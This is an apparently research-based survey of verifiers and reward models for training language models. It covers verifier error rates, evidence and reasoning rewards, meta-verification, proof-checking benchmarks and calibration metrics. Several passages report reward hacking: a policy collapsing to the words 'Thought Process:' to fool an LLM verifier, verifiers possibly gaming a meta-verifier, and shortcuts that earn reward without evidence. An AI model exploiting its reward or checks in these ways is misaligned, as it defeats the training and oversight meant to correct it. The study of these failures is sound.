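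### Rules and language models as verifiers

Three of Xin's four verifiers made only false negatives in these tests, which is typical of verifiers that follow fixed rules. Language models used as verifiers handle unusual notation better but accept more wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based verifier rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The formula above gives a gap in expected reward of 0.90 for the rule-based verifier and 0.50 for the language model. One exception is AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

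*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared Math-Verify with language models on four types of answer. At least two people checked each label. The standard set has one right and one wrong response to each of 1,000 questions. The hard set has 1,000 responses on which five strong language models had split three to two. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Set and verifier | Numbers | Expressions | Multiple choice | Text | Average |
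|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: Math-Verify | 83.6 | 72.0 | 19.4 | 8.6 | 45.9 |
| Standard: GPT-4o | 94.8 | 90.2 | 96.8 | 90.8 | 93.2 |
| Standard: Qwen3-32B | 97.6 | 94.0 | 99.0 | 92.6 | 95.8 |
| Hard: Math-Verify | 76.2 | 83.0 | 8.4 | 10.4 | 32.5 |
| Hard: GPT-4o | 71.4 | 65.9 | 75.4 | 71.3 | 72.6 |
| Hard: Qwen3-32B | 69.1 | 81.8 | 68.1 | 77.8 | 71.8 |

Math-Verify's low averages come mostly from answers that aren't formulas. Rejecting every answer would score 50% on the standard set, so bad judgement can hardly explain Math-Verify's 8.6% on text. Most likely, it couldn't read these answers and the scoring counted them as errors. On the hard set, it beats every language model tested on numbers and expressions. The comparison favours it somewhat because Yan and colleagues chose items that language models find difficult. Only 88 of the items are expressions. The language models' scores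 on the hard set are also less impressive than they look. Since 709 of the 1,000 responses are wrong, rejecting everything would score 70.9%, and GPT-4o scores only 72.6%.

The language models' errors are also concentrated in certain types of answer. On the standard set, GPT-4o's accuracy falls to 78.1% for equations, and several models wrongly rejected lists of values because the order differed from the reference. Much of the models' accuracy comes from comparing answers rather than solving the problem themselves. Qwen3-32B's accuracy drops from 95.8% to 78.9% when it doesn't see the reference answer.

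*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark with the same name, examines verifiers trained specially for this job. It contains 3,989 difficult questions in maths, physics, chemistry and biology, each with a long answer from a reasoning model. In maths, the specialised xVerify-8B was 81.6% accurate and the general model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 78.2% accurate. As in Xin's results, the two had similar accuracy but made different errors. xVerify rejected 44% of right answers and Qwen only 8%, so Qwen must have accepted many more wrong answers to end up with similar accuracy.

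The Qwen figure needs some caution. When Li and colleagues raised the limit on the verifier's output from 8 tokens to about 4,000, Qwen's accuracy barely changed, but its reported rejection rate for correct answers jumped to 52%, which is odd for a model that gives its verdict directly. Not all specialised verifiers are strict. General-verifier, which writes out its reasoning, rejected only 12% of correct maths answers and had an accuracy of 68.8%.

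Language models, like the SymPy cascade, can fail to give any verdict. With the 8-token limit, all the verifiers that reason before they answer, including Qwen3-14B, produced no valid judgement. With the longer limit, Qwen3-14B judged 91.1% of answers correctly across the four subjects, the best result in that setting. If missing verdicts were counted as errors, the same model would have ranked last with the 8-token limit.

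Higher verifier accuracy on a fixed test set brings only modest gains in training. According to Gupta and Joshi, an xVerify model was far more accurate than Math-Verify, but policies trained with it scored only 0.8 points higher. A hybrid that uses rules first and then a language model gained 2.3 points and took 25.7% more training time. Language models can also accept responses that contain no answer, a risk that rules mostly avoid. Llama-3-70B, used as a verifier, accepted on average 80.6% of responses that contained only a symbol or a stock opening phrase. In one training run with a verifier that had this weakness, 94% of the policy's outputs were eventually the words "Thought Process:".

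### An experiment in which verifier errors did little harm

A verifier error does not necessarily damage the policy. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested this with a real verifier, a set of programming tests that accepts some wrong programs. Zhang trained one group of models with the original tests, about three per task, and another with a stricter set of about 105 per task. Both groups used the same 250 tasks, random seeds and computing budget. Zhang preregistered the main analysis, including a margin of 1.5 points below which a difference would count as small.

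Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests than with the stricter ones. On 292 new tasks, scored with the stricter kind of test for both groups, the models trained with the stricter tests scored only 0.20 points higher. The upper bound on this difference was 0.75 points, half the margin. The difference also stayed within the margin for two other model families.

Some of the extra reward did go to incorrect programs. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests and judged 48% of them to be wrong (interval 36% to 61%). Most of the others failed because of faults in the stricter tests or unclear task descriptions. Zhang initially estimated the share of wrong programs at 69%, but lowered it after finding more of these faults.

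The policies don't seem to have learned to exploit the weak tests. False positives made up about 15% of rewarded programs throughout training, and the untrained models already made most of the same mistakes. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task and measured how many of those that passed the original tests failed the stricter ones. This predicted where the false positives would appear, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The errors may have done so little harm here because a weak test accepts particular wrong programs for a single task, whereas the "python" trigger in Egashira and colleagues' experiments earned reward on every question.

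There may still be some damage on the affected tasks. On the 47 new programming tasks where the original tests were also weak, the models trained with the original tests scored 1.6 points lower. But Zhang hadn't planned this comparison, five tasks account for 60% of the difference, and the difference didn't clearly appear in the other two model families.

Zhang's experiment used models with at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained them for 400 steps, although a follow-up to 800 steps also found no growth in false positives. It concerned false positives in code, while Xin found mostly false negatives in maths. Gupta and Joshi cite the closest training evidence for Xin's case, a modest gain from repairing a rule-based verifier's false negatives.

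## Claim and proof verifiers: right verdicts for wrong reasons

When a verifier compares two numbers, its verdict is usually enough, but when it checks factual claims or written proofs, its reasons matter too. By 2018, researchers in automatic fact-checking were measuring grounding separately from the verdict.

### Labels with and without evidence

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) is a collection of 185,445 short claims that people wrote by paraphrasing and altering sentences from Wikipedia. Annotators labelled each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough info", and for the first two labels they also recorded the sentences that justified the decision. A system tested on FEVER gets only the claim and has to find the evidence in Wikipedia. About 17% of the claims need more than one sentence of evidence. For example, the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most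 populous county in the USA needs one sentence that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another about the county's population.

The team's baseline system retrieved pages, picked the sentences whose wording was closest to the claim, and predicted a label. It labelled 50.91% of the test claims correctly. When a "supported" or "refuted" label counted only if the system also returned the correct evidence, accuracy fell to 31.87%. The system therefore produced more than a third of its correct labels without adequate evidence.

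A competition later that year made the stricter figure the main score. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) reports that the winning system scored 68.21% on label accuracy and 64.21% when evidence was also required. The gap between the two scores varied widely among lower-ranked systems. Columbia NLP's system and one from an unnamed team had almost the same label accuracy, 57.45% and 57.32%, but with evidence required they scored 49.06% and 22.89%. A program that answered "not enough info" to every claim would have scored 33.33%, because a third of the test claims had that label and it needs no evidence.

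The evidence score also has errors, because annotators don't find every relevant sentence and a system can lose points for citing a good one they missed. When experts searched the whole of Wikipedia with no time limit, they found that the ordinary annotators had recorded only 72.36% of the valid evidence. For the claim "Akshay Kumar is an actor", an expert listed 34 sentences as evidence. After the competition, volunteers checked the evidence that systems had cited for 618 claims and found 308 valid sets that the annotators had missed. The volunteers concentrated on claims that many systems got wrong, so this rate doesn't apply to the whole collection.

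Human annotators also gave right labels for inadequate reasons. Thorne and colleagues checked 227 of the annotated claims and found only four wrong labels. In most of the faulty annotations, the label was right but the sentences recorded as evidence didn't establish it.

### Veri-R1: rewards for format, label and evidence

He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, turned these measurements into rewards. They used GRPO to train small language models that search a text collection up to three times, then give a label and a list of evidence. The verifier is therefore the policy in this case. It earns three rewards:

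- Format: $R_{\text{format}} = 1$ if the output uses the required tags in the required way, otherwise 0.
- Label: $R_{\text{label}} = 2$ if the label is right, otherwise 0.
- Evidence: the overlap between the set of passages the verifier cites, $P$, and the true set, $G$:

$$R_{\text{evidence}} = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|P \cup G|}.$$

The evidence reward reaches 1 only if the verifier cites every true passage and nothing else. The total is

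$$R = w \cdot R_{\text{label}} + R_{\text{evidence}} + R_{\text{format}},$$

where the validity weight $w$ makes the label reward depend on the evidence. For supported and refuted claims, $w$ is 1 if the verifier cites all the true evidence, 0.5 if it cites more than half, and 0 otherwise. For "not enough info" claims, $w$ is always 1.

Suppose a claim is false, three passages together refute it, and the verifier's format is correct.

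| Label | Evidence cited | Evidence reward | Total without $w$ | Total with $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | All three passages | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Right | Two of the three and one irrelevant passage | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Right | Irrelevant passages only | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Wrong | All three passages | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Without the weight, a lucky guess earns more than a thorough search followed by a wrong conclusion. With it, the search earns more.

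He and colleagues tested the trained models on several collections, including selected FEVER claims. They report label accuracy, the share of answers that also cite all the true evidence, and the share that cite exactly the true evidence (with looser requirements for "not enough info").

| Model, on FEVER claims | Right label | Also all true evidence | Exactly the true evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
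| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 62.78% | 47.22% | 19.00% |
| Qwen2.5-3B after training | 69.56% | 55.89% | 49.11% |
| GPT-4o, no special training | 74.33% | 60.44% | 41.11% |

Label accuracy rose by seven points, while the strictest measure rose by 30. Most of that difference comes from Qwen citing fewer irrelevant passages. The share of its answers that had the right label and all the true evidence but failed the strictest measure fell from 28% before training to 7% after. GPT-4o still gives more right labels and finds the complete evidence more often, but it also cites more irrelevant passages.

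The gains don't always come from better evidence. On the FEVER claims, nearly all of the increase in the strictest measure comes from supported claims (5% to 46%) and refuted ones (2% to 47%). On SciFACT, a collection of scientific claims, more than half of the increase comes from "not enough info" claims (64% to 90%), and the model reached only 11% on supported claims and 15% on refuted ones. He et al. suggest that training made the models more cautious. But "not enough info" is also the only label for which a model can earn the full reward without any evidence.

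He and colleagues also trained models without some of the rewards. When they removed the evidence reward, the Qwen model's evidence score rose for about 40 steps and then fell, whereas it kept rising with the reward. When they removed the validity weight, both Qwen and a Llama model gave fewer answers with the right label and all the true evidence. After about 60 steps, the share of Qwen's answers that cited all the true evidence dropped sharply, then partly recovered. They think Qwen had found a shortcut, such as checking one part of a claim and guessing the rest. The only support for this explanation is a few training curves from models with 3 billion parameters.

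Overlap with a list is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but it measures only part of grounding, because a verifier can cite the right passage, misread it, and still pick the right one of three labels.

### DeepSeekMath-V2: full reward for an invented flaw

A written proof has no list of true evidence, so grounding is harder to measure. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier that reads a problem and a proof, describes any flaws and gives the proof a score. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a generally sound one with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. For training data, mathematicians scored proofs that a language model had written for competition problems. If $s$ is the expert's score and $s'$ the verifier's, the reward in the first version was

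$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}}, \qquad R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|.$$

The format reward is 1 if the output contains certain phrases and a boxed score, and 0 otherwise. Neither factor depends on the flaws the verifier describes.

Suppose the problem is to prove that if $n^2$ is even, then $n$ is even. The proof reads: "Let $n$ be even, so $n = 2k$. Then $n^2 = 4k^2$, which is even." This proves the converse, so an expert scores it 0. A verifier that outputs "the square of $2k$ is $2k^2$, so the algebra is wrong" and a score of 0 flags an error in correct algebra, but it receives the full reward of 1 because its score matches the expert's. A verifier that identifies the real flaw but rates it as minor and scores the proof 0.5 receives a reward of only 0.5.

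Shao and colleagues' solution is meta-verification, in which a second model assesses the verifier's analysis. This meta-verifier reads the problem, the proof and the analysis, and judges whether the flaws exist and justify the score. To train it, mathematicians rated analyses from the first verifier on the same scale of 0, 0.5 and 1. An analysis gets 0 if all the flaws it reports are invalid and 0.5 if only some are. It also gets 0.5 if the flaws are valid but the score doesn't fit them or the wording is inaccurate. The meta-verifier learned to predict these ratings with the same kind of format and score rewards as the verifier. Its rating then became a third factor in the verifier's reward:

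$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}.$$

These are the rewards for four analyses of the proof above, assuming correct formatting and a meta-verifier that makes no mistakes:

| Verifier's analysis | Score given | First reward | Reward with meta-verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proof shows the converse | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The algebra is wrong (invented) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
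| The proof shows the converse, a minor fault | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The proof has no flaws | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On a held-out set of proofs, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 while its scores stayed as accurate as before, so the improvement would not have shown up in verdict accuracy alone.

However, the meta-verifier that supplied the reward also measured this improvement. Some of the rise could be reward hacking, with the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier scores highly. A reference reward, such as mathematicians' ratings of analyses from before and after, would show whether this happened, but Shao and colleagues don't report one. They say their quality checks found good agreement between automatic labels and expert judgement, but they give no figures, and those labels scored proofs rather than analyses. Experts also graded the finished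 system's proofs. The system fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. These results are good evidence for the system as a whole, but they don't show how often the verifier still reports flaws that don't exist.

The 0.96 figure also does not measure how many flaws the verifier overlooks. Under the meta-verifier's rules, an analysis that reports no flaws counts as reasonable even if the proof has obvious errors. A verifier could therefore raise its average by reporting fewer flaws. This is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because calling bad proofs flawless would have produced wrong scores, and score accuracy did not change.

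Invented flaws matter because the proof generator uses the analyses to revise its proofs. For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues kept the 64 best proofs in each round, paired each with eight analyses, preferably ones that reported flaws, and asked the generator for improved versions. An invented flaw could lead the generator to rewrite a sound step and leave the real gap unfixed.

Meta-verification also affects the labels used for later training. For each new proof, the verifier writes several analyses, and the meta-verifier votes on those that report flaws. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score pass this vote, the proof gets that score. If no analysis reports a valid flaw, the proof gets a perfect score of 1, even if it has a flaw that every analysis missed. Unclear cases go to an expert or are left out. In the last two training rounds, this process completely replaced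 human labelling.

### A human check at the 2026 olympiad

The closest thing to an independent human check of this type of verifier is the official grading of a different system at the 2026 IMO. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, 2026) entered Nvidia's Nemotron models, with a search procedure and training rewards modelled on those of DeepSeekMath-V2. Official graders gave the system 30 out of 42 points, one more than it needed for a gold medal. Its internal verifier had estimated about 32, as did a jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 after the contest.

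The whole difference came from two problems for which the graders gave the system one point each. Both sets of models gave those proofs too much credit, which Moshkov and colleagues attribute to a shared blind spot. The test covered only six proofs and measured scores rather than reasons, but it suggests that agreement between models is weak evidence of correctness, even when the models come from different companies. DeepSeekMath-V2's meta-verifier isn't designed to catch this kind of error, since its rules penalise invented flaws but not overlooked ones.

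Moshkov and colleagues also examined how strict such a verifier should be. Two of their models each judged a proof eight times, and the system accepted it only if all 16 judgments gave full marks. On 300 difficult proofs, this rule accepted 1.1% of the incorrect ones and rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. Requiring only 12 of the 16 would have accepted 25.4% of the incorrect proofs and rejected 30.9% of the correct ones. They chose the strict rule because a false acceptance ends the search for better proofs, while a rejected proof stays available and the verifier's criticism guides the next revision. Frequent false rejections are therefore tolerable as long as the criticism is useful.

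The jury of models decided which of the 300 proofs were correct, so this test would also miss any kind of error that both the jury and the verifier miss. The jury gave zero to one proof that had passed the strict rule, because an explicit counterexample refutes its claim. A third Nemotron model had also given that proof full marks in all eight judgments, so adding that model to the panel wouldn't have caught the error.

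### VerifierBench: comparing a verifier's reasons with an expert's

A more direct way to measure a proof verifier's grounding is to have experts write down what is wrong with each proof. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, did this for VerifierBench, a set of 888 proofs that language models wrote for university-level problems. Experts with PhD-level training read each proof to the end instead of stopping at the first mistake. They distinguished fatal errors, which break the argument, from recoverable errors, which a small correction would fix. For each proof, they recorded the first fatal error, any recoverable errors before it, and an explanation.

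One proof in the set is meant to show that a circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves that enclose a given area. Step 5 mixes up two sign conventions, which is recoverable. Step 9 concludes that the circle is the minimum because it is the only curve that satisfies a necessary condition for one. This error is fatal because the proof never establishes that a minimum exists. A verifier that rejected the proof only for the sign error would reach the right verdict but miss the reason the proof fails.

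Kong and colleagues use gpt-oss-120b as a meta-verifier to score a verifier's reasons against the expert's notes. Accepting a valid proof always scores 1, and a wrong verdict scores 0. Rejecting an invalid proof scores 1 if the reasons match the notes fully, 0.75 if they include the main error but are incomplete or add minor false objections, and 0.5 if they match poorly. The table compares scores for verdicts alone with scores for verdicts plus reasons. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the scores on valid and invalid proofs.

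| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected: verdict alone | Same, with reasons | Balanced F1: verdict alone | Same, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 | 54.4 | 51.0 |

Grading the reasons as well as the verdicts lowered the score on invalid proofs by an average of 12.3 points and balanced F1 by 9.0 across the 11 verifiers tested. These figures understate how often the reasons were faulty, because a correct rejection keeps at least half its credit however bad the explanation is. GPT-5.5-xhigh lost 18.2 of its 73.3 points, so about half or more of its correct rejections must have had reasons that were wrong or incomplete by the experts' standard.

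Opus has the opposite profile. It rejected little more than a third of the invalid proofs, but it kept 92% of the credit for those rejections, compared with 75% for GPT-5.5-xhigh and 79% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Perhaps it rejected mainly proofs with obvious errors, which are easier to explain. (Its score on valid proofs also fell slightly, from 96.4 to 93.8, when reasons counted. The scoring rule shouldn't allow this, so the meta-verifier probably misread some of its verdicts.)

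In Kong and colleagues' detailed analysis, GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected 95 valid proofs and accepted 112 invalid ones. It rejected 94 of the valid proofs because it treated harmless omissions or unusual notation as real errors, and accepted most of the invalid ones because it missed faulty or incomplete reasoning. Its excessive strictness towards valid proofs is a different fault from that of the medical claim verifier discussed below, which lost the ability to recognise grounded claims.

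Kong and colleagues' meta-verifier agreed with human experts on 96.7% of its assessments, which makes these scores more trustworthy than those in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. But it only has to compare two explanations, one of them by an expert, while Shao and colleagues' meta-verifier has to judge whether a flaw is real without an expert's explanation. The 96.7% agreement therefore doesn't show that meta-verification works equally well without expert notes.

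The expert notes can also be incomplete, like the evidence lists in FEVER. If a verifier finds a real flaw that the expert didn't record, and it comes before the first fatal error, the rules count it as a false objection. Proofs with only recoverable errors count as invalid too, so a verifier can lose points for accepting an essentially sound proof with a slip in notation. The proofs are harder than average because Kong and colleagues favoured ones on which a smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, gave different verdicts when run repeatedly. The percentages are therefore better for comparing verifiers than for estimating how often they fail on ordinary proofs.

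Kong and colleagues then used the same scoring as a training reward for Intern-S2-Preview-35B. On 94 held-out proofs, training on verdicts alone raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 51.6% to 67.3%, and training on verdicts and reasons raised it to 72.1%. The two versions accepted almost the same share of valid proofs (65.5% and 66.1%). Rewarding good reasons may improve verdicts, but the 4.8-point difference amounts to only a few proofs, and Shao and colleagues saw no such effect. The comparison scored only the verdicts, so it doesn't show whether the reasons improved.

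### Adding or multiplying component rewards

To train on separately measured components, researchers have to combine them into a single reward. Veri-R1 mostly adds them, so a high score on one component can make up for a low score on another. DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier multiplies them, so a zero on any component makes the whole reward zero. Multiplying also lowers the reward more when several scores are middling. Three components at 0.8 average 0.8, but their product is 0.51.

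The choice has a large effect in GRPO, which compares each reward only with the others in its group. Suppose a verifier in training produces four correctly formatted outputs, and each output gets separate scores of 0 or 1 for format, verdict and reasons.

| Four outputs | Sums | Advantages | Products | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct; right verdict, invented reasons; wrong verdict, sound reasons; both wrong | 3, 2, 2, 1 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
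| Two with right verdict and invented reasons; two with both wrong | 2, 2, 1, 1 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the second group, the sum trains the verifier to give right verdicts with invented reasons, because no output in the group is better. The product avoids this, but the verifier learns nothing from the group. A product therefore works best when the verifier already sometimes gets both the verdict and the reasons right.

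A product is also more sensitive to measurement errors. If the meta-verifier mistakenly rates a faultless analysis 0, the verifier earns nothing for it. Veri-R1's validity weight has the same weakness when the evidence list is incomplete. A verifier that cites a valid but unlisted passage can lose both its evidence reward and its label reward. He and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping only claims for which GPT-4o, given enough information, produced exactly the listed label and evidence, which removed about 30% of the claims.

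In *OmniVerifier-M1*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) directly tested one drawback of multiplication, using images. Their verifier judges whether an image matches a description and, if it doesn't, draws a box around the error. The reward for the box is its overlap with the true box, calculated like Veri-R1's evidence reward but with areas instead of passages. This rule led to verdict accuracy within 0.1 points of that from having a language model assess written explanations, and it took about a thousandth of the time to compute.

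At first, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the reward for the box by the reward for the verdict, so a verifier with a wrong verdict got no feedback on where the error was. They show mathematically that this reduces the signal-to-noise ratio of the training signal for the box to at most the verifier's accuracy times what it would be with separate rewards. If the verifier is right 60% of the time, for example, the ratio is at most 60% as high. They therefore duplicated the examples with errors and used the copies only to train the verifier to locate the error.

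The theory behind separating the rewards is convincing, but the measured benefit is small. Separating them raised verdict accuracy from 66.1% to 66.8% for one model and from 67.1% to 68.0% for another. Gains on a separate test of locating objects were slightly larger, at 1.1 and 1.9 points, but both models became worse at judging images of mazes, by six and eight points.

These results are compatible with He and colleagues' ablation, in which removing a multiplication made the verifier worse, because the two multiplications work in opposite directions. The validity weight in Veri-R1 withholds the reward for the verdict when the evidence is poor, but good evidence is still rewarded when the label is wrong. Zhang and colleagues' first version withheld the reward for the reasons when the verdict was wrong. Together, the experiments favour making the reward for the verdict depend on the reasons,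 but not the other way round. This conclusion is tentative because no experiment here compares both designs on the same task.

Kong and colleagues' scale is a compromise between a sum and a product. A right verdict with poor reasons earns 0.5, always more than a wrong verdict but less than a well-explained one. In the second group in the table, this reward would still reinforce right verdicts with invented reasons, as the sum does. DeepSeekMath-V2 makes a different compromise when it trains the proof generator, which has to write a proof and then assess it. If $R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof and $R_Z$ is the reward for the self-assessment, the total is

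$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot (0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z).$$

$R_Z$ is itself the product of two scores, one for how accurately the generator grades its own proof and one for how well it justifies that grade. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the generator's self-assessment is honest and accurate, but nothing if the generator claims the proof is perfect. A correct proof earns at least 0.76, even if the generator wrongly calls it worthless. The reward is a sum so that the generator can earn something for admitting that it has failed.

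## SWE-RM: ranking, discrimination and calibration measured apart

Unlike a proof verifier that gives reasons an expert can check, SWE-RM gives only a score. Shum and colleagues released it in December 2025 and presented it at ICLR 2026. They built it after finding that two verifiers with almost the same best-of-N results had very different effects when used as training rewards.

SWE-RM scores attempts at software repair. The policy is a coding agent that receives a problem report from a real software project, then reads files, runs commands and edits code for up to 100 steps to produce a patch (a set of changes to the code). Developers usually judge an attempt by running tests that failed before the repair and should pass after it. This requires a working copy of the project, gives only a pass or a fail, and can give the wrong result when the tests are bad. SWE-RM instead reads the whole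 record of the attempt and the patch, without running any code, and predicts a single word, YES or NO. Its score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO.

Shum and colleagues trained SWE-RM on about 100,000 attempts, each labeled YES or NO using the projects' tests. They evaluated it on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of 500 repair tasks, with 32 attempts per task. Choosing the attempt with the highest score raised the success rate of Qwen3-Coder-Flash from 51.6% to 62.0% and that of Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%.

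These figures depend on the quality of the benchmark's tests. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 after auditing 138 problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder, at least 59.4% of the audited problems, or at least 82 of the benchmark's 500, had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. If a verifier correctly accepts one of these solutions, the benchmark counts that as an error. Comparisons between verifiers are more reliable than the absolute figures because every verifier faces the same tests, but a verifier trained on similar tests may have learned to make the same errors.

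### Equal selection, unequal training

Shum and colleagues trained the two early verifiers on 20,000 attempts each. The mixed-data verifier learned from several task collections and several policies, with two successes for every failure. The single-source verifier learned from one task collection and from attempts by a model other than the policy, with four failures for every success.

Best-of-N selection raised the success rate by 4.7 points with the mixed-data verifier and by 4.5 points with the single-source one. But the mixed-data verifier separated successful from failed attempts much better (its AUC was 0.095 higher), and its calibration error was about a third as large. Training with the mixed-data verifier as the reward produced steady improvement, while training with the single-source verifier was unstable and eventually collapsed.

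The team then trained a Qwen3-30B-A3B policy with four rewards: SWE-RM combined with the tests, SWE-RM alone, the tests alone, and a verifier with comparable best-of-N results but a lower AUC, which the team calls poorly calibrated. On SWE-bench Verified, the policy reached 54.8% with the combined reward and 51.8% with the tests alone. With SWE-RM alone, it improved faster at first but had weaker results later. The table gives success rates on four other benchmarks.

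| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-RM and tests | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated verifier | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

Shum and colleagues conclude that a good training reward needs discrimination and calibration, neither of which best-of-N results measure. The evidence that it needs discrimination is much stronger than the evidence that it needs calibration.

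### AUC, calibration error and the Brier score

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, counting ties as half. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores.

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares scores with observed frequencies. Shum and colleagues sort the attempts into ten bins by score. For each bin $B_m$, they take the gap between the average score and the share of attempts that succeeded, then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

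$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{success rate}(B_m) - \text{average score}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, is the average squared difference between the score $r_i$ and the outcome $c_i$, which is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (r_i - c_i)^2.$$

Lower is better. The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, and in 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split it:

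$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

Calculating the parts starts with grouping outputs that have the same score. Reliability is the average squared gap between a group's score and its success rate, so it measures calibration error, and lower is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between a group's success rate and the overall rate $\bar c$, so it is high when groups with different scores have very different success rates. Uncertainty is $\bar c(1-\bar c)$, which depends only on how often the policy succeeds.

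Suppose a verifier divides 100 attempts into two groups of 50, with 45 successes in one and 5 in the other. Half of the attempts succeed, so the uncertainty is 0.25. The table shows what happens when the verifier assigns different scores to the two groups.

| Scores | AUC | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
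| 0.5 for all | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The AUC of 0.90 comes from comparing every successful attempt with every failed one. The successful attempt has the higher score in 81% of these pairs, and 18% are ties, which count as half. Changing the scores to 0.6 and 0.4 keeps the same order, so the AUC doesn't change, but the Brier score doubles. The bottom row is the "fifty-fifty" verifier again, with the worst Brier score of the three.

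Resolution isn't quite the same as AUC. If the verifier gave 0.1 to the good group and 0.9 to the bad one, its resolution would still be 0.16, because the groups differ just as much. The AUC would fall to 0.10, and a reliability term of 0.64 would raise the Brier score to 0.73.

Measuring discrimination separately from calibration is useful because a Brier score can improve during training just because the model learns the average success rate. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes agents that learn to state how confident they are of success. Their average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, while the success rate was 0.057. At that success rate, an agent that always said 0.475 would have a Brier score of about 0.23. An agent that always said 0.057 would have a score of about 0.05, even though it couldn't tell a promising step from a hopeless one.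 The paper attributes much of the improvement in ECE and Brier score to learning the base rate, and relies on AUC as evidence of discrimination. For early steps, AUC rose by 0.05 to 0.10 with the four calibration rewards and by 0.02 with a control that rewarded only format.

### Which calibration errors survive normalisation

In an appendix, Shum and colleagues argue for two claims about calibration that don't always hold. The first is that calibrated scores make the update unbiased, meaning that training moves the policy in the same average direction as perfect labels would. The verifier that scores everything 0.5 is calibrated, but its identical rewards give the policy no direction to move in. The second is that calibration errors always make the update noisier. But halving every score ruins the calibration and, in the simple unnormalised method they analyse, halves the noise.

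Their actual training runs used normalisation, which makes many calibration errors harmless. The method was Group Sequence Policy Optimization, a relative of GRPO that calculates advantages in the same way, here from 16 attempts at each task. If a verifier stretches all the scores in a group by a positive factor $\alpha$ and shifts them by $\beta$, then

$$\frac{(\alpha r_i + \beta) - (\alpha\,\text{mean}(r) + \beta)}{\alpha\,\text{std}(r)} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

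Four attempts scored 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 get advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, and so do four attempts scored 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4. The calibration error of 0.30 in the table above therefore has no effect on the advantages. This holds even if the shift and stretch differ between tasks, so a verifier that is far too generous on one task and far too harsh on another trains the policy exactly as a calibrated one would.

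Normalisation removes useful information too. Scores of 0.11, 0.11, 0.09 and 0.09 also give +1, +1, −1 and −1, although from a calibrated verifier they would mean that each attempt had about a 90% chance of having failed.

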